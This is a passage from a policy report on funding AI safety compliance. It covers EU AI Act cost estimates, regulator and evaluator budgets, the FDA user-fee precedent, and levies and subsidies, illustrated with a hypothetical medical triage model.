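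*Due Diligence Dilemma* (Aran and Packin, 2025), a study of venture investors' checks after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, describes the same problem in practice. It argues that firms have an incentive to invest quickly and rely on one another's investigations, so that founders will see them as easy to work with. The reaction to the Responsible Innovation Labs commitments suggests that firms have some reason to worry about their reputation with founders. The newsletter Ben's Bites reported in *Responsible Innovation Lab* that critics on social media mocked the funds that signed, and that some treated the signatories as a list of investors to avoid.

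The companies that could do the most harm may be the hardest for investors to influence. The American venture capital industry's trade association reports that half of the money invested in 2025 went into 0.05 per cent of deals (NVCA, 2026). A company that attracts that much money can usually replace an investor who asks for a slower release. An unknown firm of 20 people has fewer investors to choose from, so investors' conditions are likely to constrain small companies more than frontier developers.

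For these reasons, investors should mainly support compliance with requirements set by others. An investor can ask for proof that the model meets a public limit on missed patients, or withhold half the money until an independent tester confirms it, without knowing how many missed patients are acceptable. A public limit also removes a lenient investor's advantage, because the company must meet it whoever provides the money. The commitments Paladin's group signed already work partly this way, since they refer companies to existing law and to NIST's framework.

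Grant-makers have a better claim to write their own requirements. They seldom profit from the research, and a public funder acts under a mandate from elected politicians. Their reviewers can also examine work that product law does not yet cover, as Stanford's panel did with the toxicity algorithm. But a panel of professors has no mandate to decide how much risk of a chemical attack the public should bear. Its framework is most useful as advice on reducing misuse, which a regulator could later adopt or replace.

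Sometimes a funder has no outside requirement to enforce, as is still true of the triage model's accuracy and the overall risk from frontier models. A funder that waited for one would give up its influence when changes are cheapest. It could instead make the company write down its own limit, test against it and give the results to any authority that asks. It could also attach a stricter condition to its own money. That condition should never excuse the company from a legal duty, and it should give way to any public limit that is at least as strict. The company should not be able to tell a hospital that its model is safe enough because an investor accepted the risk.

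## What does compliance cost, and who should pay for it?

Every safety requirement costs somebody money, and often the party that writes it doesn't pay for it. Developers pay for compliance work such as testing, documentation and certificates. Regulators pay their staff. Independent evaluators and safety researchers need an income that doesn't depend on what they find, and groups that represent consumers or workers need money to take part in writing standards. Most published estimates cover only the developers' costs.

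### What the EU expected in 2021

Before it proposed the AI Act, the European Commission ordered the *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) to estimate developers' costs. Renda and colleagues based their estimates on an average AI product that costs €170,000 to develop. They listed the tasks each planned requirement would create, estimated the hours each task would take using standard tables from Germany's statistical office, and discussed the results with industry experts.

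Renda and colleagues estimated that compliance would cost €29,277 a year for each product. Robustness and accuracy made up the largest share, at €10,733, followed by human oversight at €7,764. Documentation, information for users and training data accounted for the rest. The total is about 17 per cent of the development cost, and *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) still cites that percentage. But Renda and colleagues expected companies to do some of this work without a law and to get faster at it, so they lowered their estimate for 2025 by about 36 per cent, to roughly €18,700.

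Certificates would cost extra. The study estimated that an outside examination of one product would cost €16,800 to €23,000. A new quality management system (a company's documented procedures for building and checking its products) would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. The study left out lawyers' and consultants' fees because they vary widely between companies.

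A European Commission cost table gives lower figures of €6,000 to €7,000 per application for meeting the requirements, €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, and €5,000 to €8,000 a year in recurring costs. The recurring costs are mainly for the time users spend overseeing the system, so in the triage example the hospital would pay them.

Critics arrived at much higher totals. The Center for Data Innovation, part of the American think tank ITIF, warned that one high-risk product could cost a small business up to €400,000. That is roughly the study's highest estimate for setting up a quality system and maintaining it for one year. CEPS (2021), the research institute that led the study, replied that this was too high and that its own figure was for an entirely new system. Commission staff had left quality systems out of their estimate and, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High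 Risk’* (2021), said that most companies making AI already had one. Including or excluding this cost can be right, depending on the company. Medical-device law already requires a quality system, but a start-up that sells software for sorting job applications may have to build one.

The two sides also disagreed about how many products the law would cover. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) put the total cost at €100 million to €500 million by 2025, assuming that 5 to 15 per cent of AI applications would be high-risk. The Center for Data Innovation predicted more than €10 billion a year, but a Commission official told Tech Monitor that this estimate ignored the limit to high-risk uses. The Commission's assumption may have been too low, since a survey of more than 100 start-ups, described in Whittaker's *EU AI Act*, suggested that a third or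 more of AI systems could be high-risk. If the share were 33 per cent instead of 10, the total would more than triple even if the cost per product stayed the same.

### Why later estimates still disagree

The 2025 interviews by Kilian and colleagues have led to three different estimates of the yearly cost of compliance. The study itself gives €100,000 for staff. *Making digital regulation work*, a summary of the study, gives a starting figure of about €200,000 for small and medium-sized firms. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, adds the staff figure to the €200,000 or more that one medical technology company expected to pay for certification, and gets €300,000 a year. But a certificate under the AI Act can last up to five years for AI in regulated products. Over five years, a €200,000 certificate costs €40,000 a year, so the yearly total would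 be nearer €140,000.

TechRound's *Experts Comment* cites a February 2026 survey in which developers in the EU and Britain reported average losses of €94,000 to €322,000 a year per firm, which the survey attributed to legal uncertainty. Clearer guidance might reduce these losses without removing any safety duty. By contrast, seven of the 15 people surveyed for *From Obligation to Specification* (2026) reported spending less than ten hours a month on obligations such as the AI Act and data protection law. The AI Act's high-risk duties had not yet begun, so this probably understates the eventual work.

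The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimated that the Digital Omnibus, as first proposed, would save €297 million to €433 million a year.

| Proposed change | Yearly saving | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| End companies' duty to make their staff AI-literate | €222.75 million | 222,750 companies save €1,000 each |
| Delay high-risk duties until standards are ready | €68–204 million | Missing standards raise costs by 34% |
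| Move supervision of some systems to the AI Office | €3.7 million | Governments need 62 fewer staff |
| Simplify paperwork for firms just above the small-business limit | €2.5 million | 1,250 firms save €2,000 each |
| Stop registering systems exempted from the high-risk rules | €0.15 million | 1,485 firms save 2.5 hours each |

More than half of the saving comes from staff training, which has little to do with the cost of making a triage model safe. The €1,000 per company is the Commission's rough estimate. The saving from the delay depends on a survey of companies that had signed up to an EU initiative on early compliance. A fifth of respondents expected missing standards to raise their costs by more than 80 per cent, and others chose lower ranges. The average of 34 per cent counts the 40 per cent who gave no figure as expecting no increase. Without them, it would be about 57 per cent.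 The percentages could come from as few as 15 answers, so neither average is reliable.

The Commission then applied the 34 per cent to its 2021 estimate of total costs, which it had not updated. It had good reason to think that missing standards were expensive, and EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's research service, also reports that they made the burden heavier than expected. The staff document acknowledges that people would wait longer for the law's protection and considers this proportionate. But it doesn't put a monetary value on harm that might occur during the delay, so the savings for companies may not be savings for society as a whole.

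### A budget for the triage company

The budget below assumes that the triage company has no quality system, that a public authority sets a 1 per cent limit on misses, and that the company retests its model after one major update a year. The sourced figures are in 2021 prices.

| Item | One-off | Yearly | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management system | €193,000–330,000 | €71,400 | Renda and colleagues |
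| The Act's five main requirements | – | €29,277 | Renda and colleagues |
| Assessor's examination | €16,800–23,000 | – | Renda and colleagues |
| Clinicians' time to label 299 cases | €5,000 | €5,000 | Assumed: ten minutes a case at €100 an hour |
| Legal advice | €30,000 | €10,000 | Assumed |
| Tracking missed patients at hospitals | – | €20,000 | Assumed |
| Total | €244,800–388,000 | €135,677 | |

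Over three years the company would spend roughly €650,000 to €795,000. If it already had a quality system for medical devices, it would spend about €250,000, plus the cost of adapting that system to the AI Act. The largest expense, the quality system, therefore depends on whether the company already has one, not on how dangerous its model is.

Two other changes would each add about €180,000 over the same period. One is an assessor who charges €200,000, as the medical technology company expected. The other is a stricter limit of 0.1 per cent, which requires ten times as many test cases. Renda and colleagues could not have allowed for the effect of a limit in their figure of €10,733 for robustness and accuracy, because nobody had set one. Until someone does, any estimate of the cost of proving a model's accuracy will be imprecise.

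The burden also depends on sales. If only one hospital with 50,000 emergency patients a year bought the model, the yearly cost would be €2.71 per patient. If 30 such hospitals bought it, the cost would be about 9 cents per patient. A large supplier can spread the cost this way from the start, but a new company has to pay most of it before it has many customers.

### What the public pays for regulators

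Official figures for the three best-known public bodies cover different kinds of work.

| Body | Money | Staff | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | About €8 million a year for the supervisory tasks proposed in 2025, on top of its existing budget | More than 125 in 2025; the new tasks need 53 | Demand documents, order corrections and impose fines |
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year, according to its website in 2025 | More than 100 technical staff | Test models with developers' agreement and publish research |
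| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million for its predecessor, under a 2024 spending law | Not fixed in that law | Test models with developers' agreement and write voluntary guidance |

The British institute appears to be the best funded, but it cannot order a company to do anything. It spends its money on research and testing, whereas the AI Office has to build legal cases. Some of the AI Office's staff also promote the AI industry, so its headcount overstates how many people enforce the law.

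Under the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the AI Office would staff its new tasks by moving 15 people from other work and hiring 38. Only five of the 53 posts are for permanent officials, and the rest are for contract staff and experts on loan from national governments. This makes hiring quicker, but people may leave as soon as they have learned the job. The Commission expected 50 of these staff to supervise at least 230 AI systems and up to 100 more on large platforms, or between six and seven systems each, as well as hundreds of smaller ones.

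Governments have had to raise their early estimates of what enforcement requires. In 2021 the European Commission expected enforcement of the AI Act to need five full-time staff at EU level and between one and 25 in each member state. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the German government's bill on enforcing the Act, provides for 43 posts at the Federal Network Agency and 26 more at three other federal agencies. It puts the cost to public bodies at about €49 million a year, two thirds of which falls on the states and municipalities. The 2021 draft of the Act did not yet cover general-purpose models, which explains part of the increase at EU level. It explains less of the increase in Germany, where national authorities mainly supervise particular AI systems.

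German taxpayers will pay for most of this, with AI in finance the main exception. The firms that BaFin, the financial regulator, supervises already pay its costs, and the Bundesregierung leaves that arrangement in place. A bank whose AI model assesses loans will therefore contribute to its own supervision, while the triage company will not. The difference comes from how Germany has long paid for financial regulation, not from any judgement about which model is riskier.

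### Money for evaluation and safety research

Developers can pay evaluators directly, but this creates the same conflict of interest as when a company pays its own auditor. Several funds partly separate developers from evaluators.

| Fund | Who pays | Amount | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Alignment Project | UK government, charities and companies including OpenAI and Microsoft | £27 million by February 2026 | Grants of £50,000 to £1 million for research on keeping AI systems under control |
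| AI Office contracts for technical assistance | EU budget | €9.08 million, offered in 2025 | Contractors build risk models and tests for the AI Office |
| AI Safety Fund | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropists | More than $10 million, from 2023 | Grants for independent research on frontier models |
| Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals | Mainly the philanthropists Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | About $40 million | Projects must fit listed topics in technical safety research |

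Who chooses the projects matters as much as who supplies the money. OpenAI gave £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, but the UK AI Security Institute runs the programme, so researchers whose results embarrass OpenAI don't depend on it for their next grant. The AI Safety Fund offers researchers less protection because the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, took over its management in 2025. Companies contribute to both voluntarily and can stop.

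Philanthropists don't depend on a model's sales, but they can have other ties to the industry. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Relying on a few donors is also risky for evaluators, because several organisations could close at once if one donor changes priorities. Taxes provide a more stable income if a government commits to several years of funding, although a new government can still change that commitment.

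None of these funds can force a developer to give the evaluators they support access to its unreleased models. Even an evaluator with a generous grant may have to work with the public version, which won't reveal what the developer saw during training. For this kind of work, a legal right of access could be more useful than a larger grant.

### Paying the public's representatives

The EU pays four organisations to represent groups that standards bodies might otherwise neglect. These yearly averages from the European Commission cover the organisations' work on all standards, from toys to machinery, not only AI.

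| Organisation | Whom it represents | Average EU grant per year |
|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small and medium-sized firms | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million |
| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 |

The grants pay for technical work, policy work and informing members. The three organisations that represent consumers, workers and the environment receive about €2.6 million in total. Assuming a full-time expert costs €120,000 a year including travel, ETUC's whole grant would pay for three people to cover every industry.

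The European Commission also reports that, besides money, the organisations lack people with skills in standardisation, and that patchy participation at national level weakens their influence in Europe. A grant could pay for training and for experts in several national bodies, but it cannot give the organisations a vote where the rules reserve votes for the national bodies.

The list has no organisation specifically for patients, although ANEC may speak for them as consumers. On the same assumption, a grant of €240,000 a year would pay for two experts to follow the standards on medical AI. That is about 3 per cent of what the AI Office's new supervisory tasks cost. It seems a cheap way to have someone present who can object to a limit on missed patients before it becomes a standard.

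Taxes are the best way to fund this work, because if developers chose which patients' group to support, they would probably avoid the one most likely to demand a stricter limit. A compulsory levy would also be acceptable, as long as companies had no say in who received the money.

### What drug companies' fees did to drug review

American drug regulation has relied on industry fees for more than 30 years. By the early 1990s, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was taking more than two years to review many new drugs, and both patients' groups and manufacturers were unhappy. In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which let the FDA charge companies that applied for approval. In return, the agency accepted deadlines for its reviews. The fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million in the 2026 financial year, and the company owes it whether or not the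 FDA approves the drug.

The fees helped the FDA hire more staff and approve drugs faster. The first five-year programme paid for about 600 additional staff. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. Fees now pay for about two thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs. The law requires Congress to keep up its own contribution, so that fees add to public money instead of replacing it.

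The effect on safety is harder to establish. Of the drugs approved in the eight years before the law, 3.1 per cent later left the market for safety reasons, compared with 3.5 per cent of those approved in the eight years after it. This difference could easily be due to chance. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were several times as likely to be withdrawn as drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed some of the data, and the researchers corrected the data but kept their conclusion. Their result suggests that hurried decisions came more from the deadlines attached to the fees than from the fees themselves.

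Faster review also gave patients earlier access to drugs, which Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs later withdrawn had caused the loss of at most 56,000 years. These figures rest on assumptions about the value of each drug, but they show why judging the fee system only by withdrawals would be unfair.

Critics say the fees let industry capture the FDA, so that it came to serve the companies it regulates. They point out that the programme expires every five years and that the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry before each renewal. If Congress let the programme lapse, the agency could lose much of its staff. In a survey of FDA reviewers that government inspectors published in 2003, 18 per cent said they had felt pressure to approve a drug despite their reservations. This is worrying, but the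 survey could not show that the fees caused the pressure, since politicians and patients also want quick approvals.

The early rules on spending the money caused a clearer problem. For the first ten years, the FDA could use the fees to review drugs before sale but not to monitor them afterwards. Congress relaxed this restriction in 2002 and again in 2007, after the painkiller Vioxx had stayed on sale for five years despite causing heart attacks.

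An AI regulator could take the money without copying all of these terms. The law could set a permanent levy, let the regulator extend a deadline when evidence is missing, and allow it to spend the income on monitoring after release. It should also keep developers from negotiating the regulator's goals in private. But drug companies need the FDA's approval and will pay to get it sooner, while most frontier developers don't need anyone's approval to release a model, so they would have less reason to support a levy.

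### Matching the payment to the bill

| Way to pay | Where it fits best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | Design, routine tests and documentation | Hard on small firms; the developer may buy the least it can |
| Taxes | Public representatives, basic research, setting limits on risk | Budgets change with governments |
| Industry levy | Supervision and outside evaluation | Regulator may come to depend on the industry |
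| Reduced fees for small firms | Certificates and examinations | Someone else has to cover the discount |
| Grants | Shared tests and research that nobody can sell | May pay for work that a company would have done anyway |
| Investors | Early costs, before a company has customers | They expect the money back |

Developers should pay for most of their own compliance, because the price of a product then includes the cost of making it safe. If taxpayers paid for the triage company's tests, hospitals might choose its model over a simpler tool that needed less testing. The company can recover the cost from the hospitals that buy its model, and an investor can advance the money until enough hospitals have bought it.

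Small firms have a fair claim to help with the cost, since a patient needs the same protection whatever the size of the supplier. Under Article 62 of the AI Act, assessors must take small firms' needs into account and reduce the fees they charge them in proportion to their size. The triage company might pay €11,500 for an examination that normally costs €23,000. The assessor then has to recover the difference from larger clients or do less work. Governments could prevent weaker examinations by paying the difference themselves. They should not help small firms by loosening the limit on missed patients.

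A levy is a better way than taxes to fund the supervision of frontier developers, because a few large companies create most of the work. The EU already charges the largest online platforms for their supervision, up to 0.05 per cent of their worldwide net income. The proposal for the AI Office's new tasks included no such fee and relied on EU budget funding instead. For a levy on AI developers, revenue would be a better base than net income, because companies that spend heavily on computing power can make a loss and would then owe nothing. Small firms would be exempt.

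### Does a subsidy buy more safety?

If the law already requires the triage company to test 299 cases, a €5,000 grant for those tests moves the bill from the company to taxpayers without making the model safer. The grant might still help patients indirectly, by keeping a good small company in business or attracting new competitors. But a government that wants those results should count the companies the grant kept in the market, and not claim that it paid for extra tests.

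A subsidy raises safety when it pays for something the company would otherwise leave out. For example, suppose a worthwhile test costs €200,000 but would save the company's owners only €100,000. They would refuse to run it on their own, but would agree if a public grant covered a little over half the cost. A legal requirement would get the test done without public money, although it might drive a small company out of the market. The grant makes more sense where regulators don't yet know enough to write a requirement.

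Public money can go furthest on things that many companies can share. Suppose ten companies sell triage models and each pays clinicians €5,000 to label its own 299 cases. For the same total of €50,000, a public body could label 3,000 cases and test all ten models on them. The larger set would be enough to test each model against a limit of 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent. The public body could also make sure that the set included enough children.

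Companies could pass a shared test by training their models on its cases, if they got hold of them, or by retrying until they got lucky. The body would have to keep the cases secret, limit attempts and replace the set regularly. If the cases left out a rare condition, all ten models could pass with the same weakness. The body would therefore need money every year for new cases from different hospitals, and governments often find yearly funding harder to provide than a single launch grant.
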